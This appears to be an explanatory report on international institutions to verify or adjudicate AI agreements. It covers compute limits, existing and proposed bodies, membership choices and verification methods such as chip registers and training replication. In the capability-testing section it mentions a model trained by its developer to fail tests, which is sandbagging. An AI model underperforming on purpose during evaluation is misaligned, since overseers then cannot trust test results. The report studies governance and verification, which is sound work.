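# Designing and judging international bodies that verify or adjudicate advanced AI

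## What these bodies would do, and what exists in 2026

States would create an international AI verification body by treaty, and its staff would check whether those states keep an agreement about their most powerful AI systems. An adjudicating body would be a court, tribunal or panel that rules on their disputes about the agreement. Other fields already have both. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected civilian nuclear plants since the 1960s, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has inspected chemical plants and weapons stocks since 1997, and the International Court of Justice has decided disputes between states since the 1940s. As of December 2026, no international body appears to have a right to inspect AI development, or compulsory jurisdiction over it (the power to hear a case without asking the accused state for fresh consent). Most of the evidence on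 how such a body would perform therefore comes from these older fields, which are only loosely comparable. For example, a building full of AI chips can train a language model one week and forecast the weather the next, while a uranium enrichment plant has few other uses.

### What there is to check

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust little by little until the model's outputs fit its training data. This process is called a training run. Its size, or compute, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, each of them one addition or multiplication. For language models, engineers estimate compute as about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens thus needs roughly $6 \times 10^{12} \times 1.7 \times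 10^{13} \approx 10^{26}$ operations.

Ordinary computers cannot do this in any useful time, so developers buy specialised chips. Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, peaks at about $10^{15}$ operations a second in the number format usual for training, and a real run gets perhaps 40% of that. One such chip would need nearly 8,000 years for the run above. Thirty thousand of them, wired together, would need a little over three months and, with cooling and networking, would draw something like 40 megawatts, as much as a town. They are housed, powered and cooled in a building called a data centre. Newer chips are faster and reduce these figures, but a frontier run is still a large industrial operation, with deliveries, substations and electricity bills. People who design verification schemes are drawn to compute because an outsider has some hope of seeing an operation this large, but almost none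 of seeing a clever idea for training a model with less compute.

### Why a promise may not be enough

Suppose two rival states, A and B, are negotiating an agreement that would require each to declare every training run above $10^{26}$ operations (an illustrative threshold) to an inspectorate. The agreement would allow any declared run. Even so, A may refuse to sign, or sign and cheat, if it cannot check whether B is complying.

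A little game theory shows when. Let $R$ be the value to A of both states keeping the agreement, $P$ the value of both ignoring it, $S$ the value of keeping it while B secretly trains a more powerful model, and $T$ the value of cheating while B keeps faith. $S$ is the worst of the four. If A thinks that B will keep the agreement with probability $p$, then A does better to keep it too only if

$$pR + (1-p)S > pT + (1-p)P.$$

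Suppose first that A would rather have mutual restraint than a secret lead, so that $R$ exceeds $T$. The condition then becomes

$$p > \frac{P-S}{(P-S)+(R-T)}.$$

With $R=6$, $T=5$, $P=4$ and $S=0$, A needs to be more than 80% sure that B will keep its word. Inspection can raise $p$ by letting B show that it keeps its word. It can also raise $S$ by alerting A to a secret run early enough for A to catch up. If $S$ rises from 0 to 3, A needs only 50% confidence. If A would instead prefer the secret lead, so that $T$ exceeds $R$, no amount of trust in B will keep A honest, and inspection works only if B can detect the cheating and penalize it.

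The numbers are invented, and governments don't rank outcomes this neatly. States also sign agreements they cannot check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it. The model is still right that fear of being the only honest party can prevent an agreement that both sides would prefer to have.

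### Four jobs

Suppose that in the second year of the agreement, A's satellites photograph a new hall in B that has a 30-megawatt power line and that B has not declared.

Someone first has to collect evidence. State A has satellite pictures from its national technical means (a state's own tools for watching others). An inspectorate with a right of entry could add electricity records, a chip count and logs of what the chips ran.

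The next task is to find the facts. The inspectors work out from the records that 20,000 chips ran for 180 days, which at the speeds given above comes to about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations. B accepts the figure but says the chips carried out two runs of about $6 \times 10^{25}$ each, both below the threshold. A replies that the second run started from the parameters the first had produced. Whether it did is still a question of fact, which logs or stored copies of the model could settle.

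Suppose A is right. Someone must then decide whether B broke a rule, which depends on whether "a training run" in the agreement includes the continuation of an earlier one. Logs can't settle this because it is a question about what the text means. A judge, an arbitrator, a committee of diplomats or the two parties themselves could interpret it.

Last comes the response: a demand that B file a late declaration, a suspension of A's own duties, trade measures, or nothing.

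In this report, verification means gathering and weighing evidence, up to giving a technical opinion on compliance. Adjudication means a third party's ruling, under law, on a disputed term, which binds both states. One institution need not do everything. In the nuclear field, the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors gather evidence, its Board of Governors decides on non-compliance, and the UN Security Council can impose sanctions. A government that lets foreign engineers read its power meters may well balk at letting them interpret its treaties, so the designer of an AI body has to decide separately who does each job.

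### Three tests

We can ask three questions about any candidate for these jobs. First, is it impartial? Would the inspectors have asked the same things of A if B's satellites had taken the picture? Second, is it reliable? How often would it miss such a hall, and how often would it accuse one that really does forecast the weather? Third, does it do better than what the two states would otherwise use, chiefly satellites, spies and phone calls to each other?

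A body can pass one test and fail another. For example, an inspectorate that never finds any state in violation treats all states alike but is worthless. A body's value also depends on the alternatives. Even a mediocre inspectorate may be a large gain where the parties would otherwise be guessing, while an excellent one may add little where satellites already show enough.

### What exists in December 2026

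Governments have set up several international AI bodies since 2024. National institutes that test models also cooperate across borders, but they answer to their own governments.

| Body | Standing in December 2026 | Nearest approach to the four jobs |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly set its terms in August 2025 | Facts about the technology in general, not about a state's compliance |
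| UN Global Dialogue | First session in July 2026 | None; a forum for discussion |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 signatories; entry into force unconfirmed | None reported |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Open for signature since September 2024 | States report on their own conduct |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed in September 2026 | Whatever evidence one side chooses to send the other |

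The two UN bodies, whose terms the General Assembly set in Resolution 79/325, have the widest membership. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarize existing research in an annual report, much as the UN's climate panel does for climate science. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others. In the running example, the Panel could explain what a run of $10^{26}$ operations makes possible, but it has no right to ask B what happened in the hall. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, judges that these initiatives cannot produce binding regulation and adds that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty on AI.

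Of the new institutions, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) looks most like a conventional treaty body. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. The number has since reached 38. WAICO has a decision-making Council of all its members and a Secretariat. According to Magliveras, Article 3 gives it the tasks of matching supply and demand for AI among members, building capacity, aligning national strategies and technical standards, encouraging open-source work, and cooperating with the UN and other organisations. The same article limits it to civilian AI.

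Nothing on that list requires anyone to check on a member. Magliveras mentions neither a power of inspection nor a compromissory clause (an article in which the parties accept in advance that a named court or tribunal may decide their disputes). The agreement may still contain one, since he does not discuss Articles 11 to 14 or Article 16, and dispute clauses usually come near the end of a treaty. He raises the possibility that WAICO could issue binding principles without a further treaty, but someone would still have to check whether states followed them.

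The Council's voting procedure gives some idea of how it would decide whether a member had broken the rules, if it ever took on that job. The Council needs two-thirds of its members present for a quorum and seeks consensus. If it can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members the quorum is 26, and if all 26 vote, 18 states carry the motion. (Magliveras's figures, for smaller memberships, are slightly too low.) So governments, each with its own relations to B, would decide by majority whether B broke the rules. Under Article 9 the organisation may also take money from companies, individuals and outside governments, provided that the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. This is unremarkable for a body that promotes cooperation, but an inspectorate with the same rule could take money from the firms whose data centres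 it visits.

WAICO may not legally exist yet. Its founding agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. China ratified first, as its foreign ministry confirmed on 9 November (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026). Russia's government followed with a decree, reported on 18 November (Kazakov, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026). The Russian business site Klerk.ru, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), dates the agreement's entry into force to 26 November. But it gives the same date for the Russian decree and names no third state that has ratified, so the date may apply only to the decree.

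The organisation has nonetheless held its first summit, in Beijing, where Iranian delegates proposed a department for AI ethics and called for affordable access to computing power for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. China's spokesman likewise described the organisation's focus as practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. These members want more compute, and their agenda does not obviously include a scheme to declare or limit large training runs. The United States, one of the two leading AI powers, is also absent. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the 29 original signatories.

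Western governments have put more effort into the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation, opened the treaty for signature on 5 September 2024. Its parties undertake to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, to report periodically on what they have done, and to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The parties write the reports themselves, and no tribunal is guaranteed a role. By Magliveras's count in August 2026, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed and none had ratified. If that is right, the convention is not in force, because it needs five ratifications.

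The convention excludes national defence, and the UN bodies and WAICO deal only with non-military AI. This would be a serious gap for A and B. A large training run has no fixed purpose, since the same model may draft contracts and plan military operations. A state could therefore classify any run it wanted to hide as defence.

Washington and Beijing do discuss military uses of AI. After a summit on 25 September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. The American text uses the Trump administration's term for the technology, "super intelligence" or SI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". The texts also differ on when the next exchange is due, which is "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Such differences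 are harmless in a series of talks, but in an agreement on training runs they could lead to a dispute over a single word, and the two states have named nobody to resolve it.

The channel comes closer to evidence-gathering than the other arrangements, but not very close. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. A could use it to ask about the hall, and B could answer as it pleased. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a somewhat fuller account on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Sharing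 testing methods is useful, but it doesn't let either side see the other's results.

Trump and Xi reached one reported understanding when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff also relays a vaguer account from Xinhua, in which Xi spoke of working together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding, so the evidence for its more specific terms is a television interview with Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. Neither Rediff nor VOA reports that the new dialogue held a session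 in Shenzhen, or that the two sides settled how the incident channel would work. Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and that position would have to soften considerably before his government let foreign inspectors into an American data centre.

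## Choosing a form: the bodies that have been proposed

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals for new bodies into seven models by what the body would do: build scientific consensus, build political consensus and set norms, coordinate policy, enforce standards or restrictions, respond to emergencies, run joint research, or distribute benefits.

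The bodies that exist today fit this scheme fairly well. The UN's scientific panel belongs to the first model and its Global Dialogue to the second. WAICO combines policy coordination with the distribution of benefits, and the US-China incident channel is a limited form of emergency response. Nobody has yet built the fourth model, an enforcement body, which is the kind that would inspect B's undeclared hall.

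It may also be the hardest to build. The review warns that people who propose copies of decades-old organisations often underestimate how much has changed since. States now tend to stretch existing norms and institutions instead of founding new ones, and the United States has been moving from treaties towards nonbinding agreements. Export controls can slow a rival, and existing international law already applies to much of what states do with AI, but neither lets one state inspect another's data centres. An existing agency could do so if its members gave it the power, but that would take much the same negotiation as founding a new one.

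An agency and the agreement it polices can be created at different times. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which gave it most of its present work, entered into force only in 1970. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) treats the agency and the treaty as separate institutions, alongside national regulation and a US-led partnership of allies. In October 2026, roughly 400 scientists called for a body to set containment standards (rules for keeping AI systems under control). Such a body could also start work before any state accepts a limit on training.

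### An agency that can outvote a great power

The most detailed design for an enforcement body comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group. MIRI wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task) until someone knows how to make it safe. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA).

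This agency would have a far stricter mandate than the inspectorate in the example of A and B. The treaty would ban any training run above $10^{24}$ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the example, and states would have to report runs above $10^{22}$ and wait for approval. They would also have to move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into buildings that the agency monitors. The agency could order a permitted run to pause if the model showed worrying abilities. It would also monitor chip factories and decide which AI research to ban.

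The proposed body has three organs: a Conference of the Parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. The Conference, in which every member state has one vote, sets overall policy, adopts the budget and elects part of the Council. The Secretariat, under a Director-General, does the monitoring and proposes changes to the technical rules. In an emergency the Director-General can change a compute threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

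The Executive Council holds most of the power. It has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten for states the Conference elects to two-year terms. The Council approves short-notice inspections of suspect sites. It also decides whether a state has violated the treaty, and if so it can demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

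The ISIA's Council copies the Security Council's seating but not the veto held by its permanent members. Each member has one vote, and a majority is enough for almost every decision. Ordering an inspection takes eight of the 15 votes, so eight of the ten elected members could send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre over the objections of all five permanent members. Appointing the Director-General takes ten votes, so the elected members could also do that alone if they all agreed. A finding of violation might need only six votes, because ten members make a quorum and the draft does not specify whether it requires a majority of all members or of those voting. By contrast, a special exemption for a safe activity such as medical AI needs two-thirds.

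The great powers have accepted something like this for chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a 41-member council without vetoes, which decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. But a state that gives up chemical weapons still has bombs and missiles to use instead. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* reports no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If governments come to see advanced AI as such a technology, the chemical weapons precedent is weak evidence that they would let eight other states decide who inspects it.

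A second difficulty is that the Council is made up of governments. The draft describes it as helping to adjudicate, but the accuser and the accused may both sit on it, and the articles on voting and disputes do not require either to abstain. The draft does not create a court. If the vote goes against B, B can reasonably ask whether the eight states that voted against it did so after reading the logs or just because they disliked B.

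### The same limits with two vetoes

In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team proposed a rather different institution in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The agreement keeps the book's limits of $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations, its monitoring of chips and much of its wording, but drops the ISIA and the Conference of the Parties. It has an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body that does roughly the work of the book's Secretariat.

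All "proactive" decisions of this Council need consensus, and each member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. The Council sets policy and adopts the budget, which the book's draft assigns to the Conference, and only Council members pay. According to MIRI's *Summary*, consensus in the Council is enough to amend the agreement, whereas any state, however small, can block an amendment under the book's draft. Other states may join the November agreement, and their representatives would help staff the division that controls research, but they get a vote on the Council only if its existing members admit them to it.

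Suppose that A and B are the two Council members when A's satellites photograph the hall. The Council has to approve a short-notice inspection, so B can block one at its own site. B can also block a finding of violation if that counts as a proactive decision. It is hard to see how the Council could then be the neutral arbitrator that MIRI says it might be, since one of its two members is accusing the other.

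The double veto works much better for declared activity. A monitored training run needs the approval of both American and Chinese inspectors on site, so either side can stop it. A consensus rule strongly favors whatever happens when the parties disagree. Under the November agreement, disagreement keeps a declared run from starting, but it also keeps inspectors out of a suspicious building.

Scher and colleagues accept this because they expect the United States and China to check each other with their own intelligence services, rather than rely on the Council to catch cheating. They point to the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, under which each party was responsible for its own verification. In practice, each superpower would decide for itself whether the other had broken the agreement. That could be enough for two states with satellites and large spy agencies, but a third state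 that had opened its own data centres to monitoring would have to take the word of one of them.

The paper also compares the Council to "the NPT's Board of Governors". The comparison is weak because the Board, which belongs to the IAEA, has 35 members and can outvote any of them, while the Council would act by consensus. This difference would matter more as the Council grew, because each new member would add a veto. If each member independently approved a reasonable request 90% of the time, two members would both approve it 81% of the time, and five would all approve it 59% of the time. The real rates would be lower because members under suspicion are the least likely to approve.

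Great powers have a reason not to sign the book's draft, because its Council could find against them, while the November text is easier for them to sign because its Council can hardly ever do so. A designer could ease this tradeoff by letting inspectors report facts that no member can suppress, even if members still vote on what the facts mean. The book's draft does a little of this, since the agency must give every party enough information to judge for itself if it determines that a declared run violated the treaty.

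### Checking the regulator

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would check governments, whereas MIRI's bodies would monitor chips directly. The organisation would set minimum standards for how a state regulates civilian AI, audit the state's regulator, and certify the whole jurisdiction if the regulator passes. Certified states would refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to them.

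Three existing bodies work in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states supervise their airlines, and other governments can bar airlines from states that supervise them badly. The International Maritime Organization audits how states enforce shipping rules. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then become wary of dealing with those countries.

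This arrangement appeals to a government that dislikes foreign inspectors, because its own officials visit its companies and the international auditors mostly see those officials. The organisation should also need fewer staff than one that monitors every large cluster. But the design assumes that the regulator wants to find violations. A competent regulator might well catch the undeclared hall if a private company in B built it, but if B's defence ministry built it, the regulator may know nothing, or may know and keep quiet. B would keep its certificate in either case. The design also covers only civilian AI, so it excludes military training.

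The trade limits do give states a reason to join. Suppose that trade in chips and AI products is worth 10 to a state, that complying with the standards costs it 4, and that certified states account for a share $s$ of the trade. If certified and uncertified states cannot trade these goods with each other, joining is worth $10s-4$ and staying out is worth $10(1-s)$. Joining pays when

$$10s-4 > 10(1-s), \quad\text{that is, when } s>0.7.$$

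A club therefore has trouble attracting members while it is small, but needs little effort to do so once it passes a certain size. For chips, a few states could reach that size quickly. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. China would be the hardest to persuade to join, because it has its own chipmakers and a huge domestic market that the club cannot close.

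*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also relies on national bodies but gives them more power. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty it proposes would set a compute threshold above which auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and governance. An international network of AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

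An outsider would learn things from audits that a chip count can't show, such as whether a model helps people make weapons or whether a thief could copy it. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that governments can set limits on the development and release of frontier AI that independent auditors can check. But the institutes answer to their own governments, and a network of them has to settle who decides when A's institute wants to pause a run in B and B's institute does not. The obvious options are a vote among institutes or a veto for the host, which is the same choice as between MIRI's two councils, except that scientists would decide.

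### Agreeing first on less, or on much more

Some proposals would put off the hardest questions by starting with a framework convention, which states common aims and sets up a procedure for negotiating protocols, the later agreements that contain the actual duties. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines the prospects of such a convention for AI. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, outlines one. The aims of that convention are to share the benefits of AI, reduce global risks and make decisions about humanity's future legitimate. One of its protocols would deal with threats to public safety and security.

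This method worked well for ozone but disappointed on climate. States signed a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985, and only two years later they agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which cut the chemicals that destroy ozone. They signed the climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding cuts, agreed at Kyoto in 1997, did not take effect until 2005, and emissions kept rising. A slow sequence is poorly suited to AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability threefold each year. At that rate, the compute needed would fall ninefold even in the two years the ozone talks took, so models below a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations could be much more capable by the time a protocol was ready.

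A convention could still be useful early if it settled how to make later decisions. For example, it could name the body that will hear disputes before any country has a dispute it wants to win. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) proposes a commission to run its agreement and a separate tribunal to hear disputes. If the tribunal's judges were independent of governments, a country that lost a vote in the commission could still get an impartial hearing.

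At the other extreme, states could give the dangerous work to a single international project and forbid it everywhere else. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* calls this an International Monopoly and notes that many scholars and policymakers preferred this approach in the early nuclear era. A monopoly would require less invasive monitoring, perhaps because inspectors who found a large training run outside the project would not have to work out whether it was permitted. But every state, including the leaders, would give up sovereignty by depending on a project that none of them controlled. The paper compares the monopoly with a non-proliferation regime and a verification-based one and concludes that it is too soon to tell which is most feasible.

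| Design | Mandate | Members | Main powers | Who decides on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Superintelligence Agency | Prevent superintelligence; cap training runs | Any state that joins | Inspect sites, monitor chips, pause runs | 15-seat Council, by majority |
| US-China coalition | The same | United States and China, then others | Much the same, subject to either's veto | Council, by consensus; in practice each superpower for itself |
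| Jurisdictional certification | Minimum standards for regulating civilian AI | Any state that joins | Audit regulators; grant or refuse certificates | The organisation, with members applying trade limits |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Strict oversight above a compute threshold | States, through their safety institutes | Audit developers; pause development | The network of institutes |
| Framework convention | Share benefits, reduce risks, decide legitimately | Open to states generally | Whatever each protocol grants | Whomever the convention or each protocol names |

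### Who should belong

The proposals differ most on membership. Some designers want nearly every state to join from the start, others want a club of like-minded states, and others think the United States and China should begin alone.

The case for universal membership is that if a sufficiently powerful model could cause a catastrophe anywhere, a ban that covers only some countries gives companies a reason to move to the others. People everywhere would also bear the consequences, which is a decent argument for giving their governments a say. The NPT has near-universal membership, with 191 parties, but some of the states that most wanted nuclear weapons are outside it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built them, and North Korea left and did the same.

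Universality also gives votes to many states with no frontier AI. If the ISIA had 190 members, its Conference would have a quorum of 96, and if it decided by a simple majority of those voting, as few as 49 states could set policy for American and Chinese laboratories. A body open to every recognised state would still have trouble including Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but which most governments do not recognise. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. For tracking chips, getting this arrangement right is probably more important than getting the last fifty states to sign.

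Advocates of a club would start with states that already agree. An essay in Lawfare, an American outlet on law and national security, argues that one state's rules are not enough because others may loosen their laws to attract AI business. It adds that a US-endorsed plan to share the gains from AI would compete with what China offers developing countries. A club can move quickly, and if its members control the chip supply, it can restrict trade to get others to join. Belfield's plan follows a similar order. It brings in the remaining AI projects in its fourth phase and leaves agreements with adversaries to the fifth.

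A club that denies China chips while keeping it out gives it a strong reason to make its own, and the club will find those chips harder to count later. China may also see the eventual offer of membership as an invitation to obey rules that its rivals wrote. In May 2026, OpenAI proposed a US-led body that would include China. That plan avoids leaving China to the end but still asks it to accept American leadership. Verification is mainly meant to reassure states that distrust each other, so it is least needed in a club made up only of allies.

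Countries other than the United States could also form a club. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, together with EU members, to make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency. The plan would give the middle powers some leverage over companies that want to sell to them, but little over a model that a government trains only for its own use, which is the kind of model that A and B have most reason to fear.

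The case for a bilateral body is that advanced AI development is concentrated in the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years. On these figures, adding China to an American halt would delay competitors far longer than adding any other single country. Two governments can also reach and amend an agreement faster than 190 can. Scher and colleagues expect that the two could then bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or by imposing sanctions if those offers failed.

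A bilateral agreement is probably the best place to start, since an agreement that omits either country cannot reassure the other. But a couple of years is not long, and the estimate is already a year old in a field that changes quickly, so the agreement would need a way to admit other states almost immediately. MIRI sketches a sequence in which the two governments first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then open secure channels and warn each other of major training runs. Next they negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them together, and only then do they bring in other states. The incident channel of September 2026 is part of the second step, although neither government is known to have promised to warn the other of its training runs.

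The two founders would also have to decide early how a larger Council will vote. The permanent members of the Security Council have kept their vetoes since 1945, and Washington and Beijing would probably keep theirs too. If they want a Council of five or ten members to be able to find a member in violation, they should write a voting rule that allows it into the first agreement.

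## Writing rules that an inspector can check

A council can vote on whether B broke a rule only if the agreement contains a rule that inspectors can test against evidence. They could not test "No state shall build dangerous AI." *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban superintelligence, which it defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that ability, so the draft presumes that unauthorized AI development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors then need only count computing operations, without establishing what B intended or what its model can do.

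The rule must define carefully how operations are counted. Chips can work in more or less precise number formats, so the draft counts either the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Otherwise B could lower its reported total by switching to 8-bit numbers. The draft also sets a separate limit of $10^{23}$ operations for post-training, meaning any training after a model's first, main run. But it doesn't specify whether several post-training runs on the same model are counted together, so B could argue that ten runs of $9 \times 10^{22}$ each are all legal. A better rule would count every operation used to produce a model's parameters, including those used for any earlier model it started from.

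Such a rule would not settle the factual dispute about B's hall, where A alleges that the second run continued the first. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a requirement that could. A developer who declares a new model would have to set its starting parameters with random numbers from a source that inspectors can check. If the first saved copy doesn't match those numbers, the run wasn't new.

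Even a well-drafted rule may fail to achieve its purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, points out that inspectors may prove that a model took fewer than a given number of operations even if nobody knows whether the limit makes the world safer. The choice of what to limit therefore matters as much as the quality of the inspection.

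### Five things a rule could limit

**Chip location.** Under the MIRI draft, each state would give the agency a register of the locations, quantities and serial numbers of the chips in its clusters. It would update the register at least every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days ahead. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras. Chips could also help verify their own location by answering signals from servers at known locations. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. But each chip signs its answers with a secret key, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that anyone who extracts the key can fake the location.

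A register shows where the declared chips are, but not what they compute. Inspectors would look for undeclared chips by comparing the register with factory output. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest but might leave about a million unaccounted for. A state that had collected all of those could fill more than thirty clusters of 30,000 chips.

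**Compute per training run.** Inspectors would get logs of what the chips ran and check them by what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, which means adding up the work they have confirmed and calculating whether the remaining chip-hours are enough for a violation. B's hall could perform about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations in its 180 days. If inspectors confirmed 95% of them, the other 5% would come to about $6 \times 10^{24}$. That is too little to break a limit of $10^{26}$ but six times the MIRI draft's limit of $10^{24}$. A stricter limit therefore requires inspectors to confirm a larger share of the hall's work.

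To confirm a declared training run, inspectors can repeat part of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, together with the data and code. The inspectors pick two successive copies, train the earlier one on trusted chips with the declared data, and check whether the result matches the later one, allowing for small differences between machines. A match is strong evidence that this stretch of training happened as declared. It doesn't show what the model can do or whether there were other runs on chips the inspectors don't know about.

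**Model capability.** A rule could instead forbid models that, say, give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. This is much closer to what people fear. Inspectors would receive test results and need proof that the developer had submitted the right model. Confidential computing, which some chips already offer, could help with that proof by letting two parties run agreed code on data that neither can read. The harder problem is that tests can miss capabilities. The model may do better with a cleverer prompt, or its developer may have trained it to fail. In a March 2026 summary of Scher and Thiergart's work, MIRI judged that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. A capability rule also tends to catch a model after it exists, although inspectors could test intermediate copies during training.

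**Deployment.** Rules on use could require a company to serve only models that have passed their tests. Inspectors would compare a digital fingerprint of the model on the company's chips with that of the tested model, and might sample records of requests and answers. A match proves that the company is running the approved model on those chips, but doesn't reveal copies running elsewhere. The records don't always show whether a use was harmful, since a request to find flaws in a bank's software looks the same whether it comes from the bank's security team or a thief. Harack and colleagues consider deployment generally harder to regulate than development, partly because a small amount of use could be enough to design a weapon. They think states could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent, even after five years of serious effort.

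The MIRI draft would also restrict research into better training methods, more efficient chips, and training spread over many sites. Evidence would come from interviews, checks on where researchers work, and auditors placed in high-risk organisations. The draft cites an estimate by David Luan, who headed an Amazon AI laboratory, that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model. Tracking 150 people is feasible, but an unknown researcher can still test a new idea in a training run too small to need reporting.

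AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes broader access through "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's AI companies, with permission to read messages, code and records of computing jobs. They could check rules that can't be checked by counting chips, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research on their own. The commentary is persuasive that this needs no new technology, but less so on cheating, because inspectors would rely on the company's existing monitoring systems, and a government that wanted to cheat could move the forbidden work to an undeclared laboratory.

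For A and B, the most workable combination is probably a chip register, a compute limit for choosing which runs to inspect, and capability tests for the models those runs produce. Everything else depends on the register, since no one can account for the work of chips they haven't found. Research rules are the most intrusive, but only they would slow the progress that makes compute limits outdated.

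### Which methods are ready

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance largely on its own.

| Layer | What inspectors would learn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Traces of what each chip ran | A state may not trust the maker; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with declared work | Unsolved problems in analysis; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
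| Analog sensors | Power use and similar readings, to compare with declared work | Developers may fake a workload; checks need a trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff report | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Whatever agents, intercepts and hacking reveal | Other states can't easily check it |

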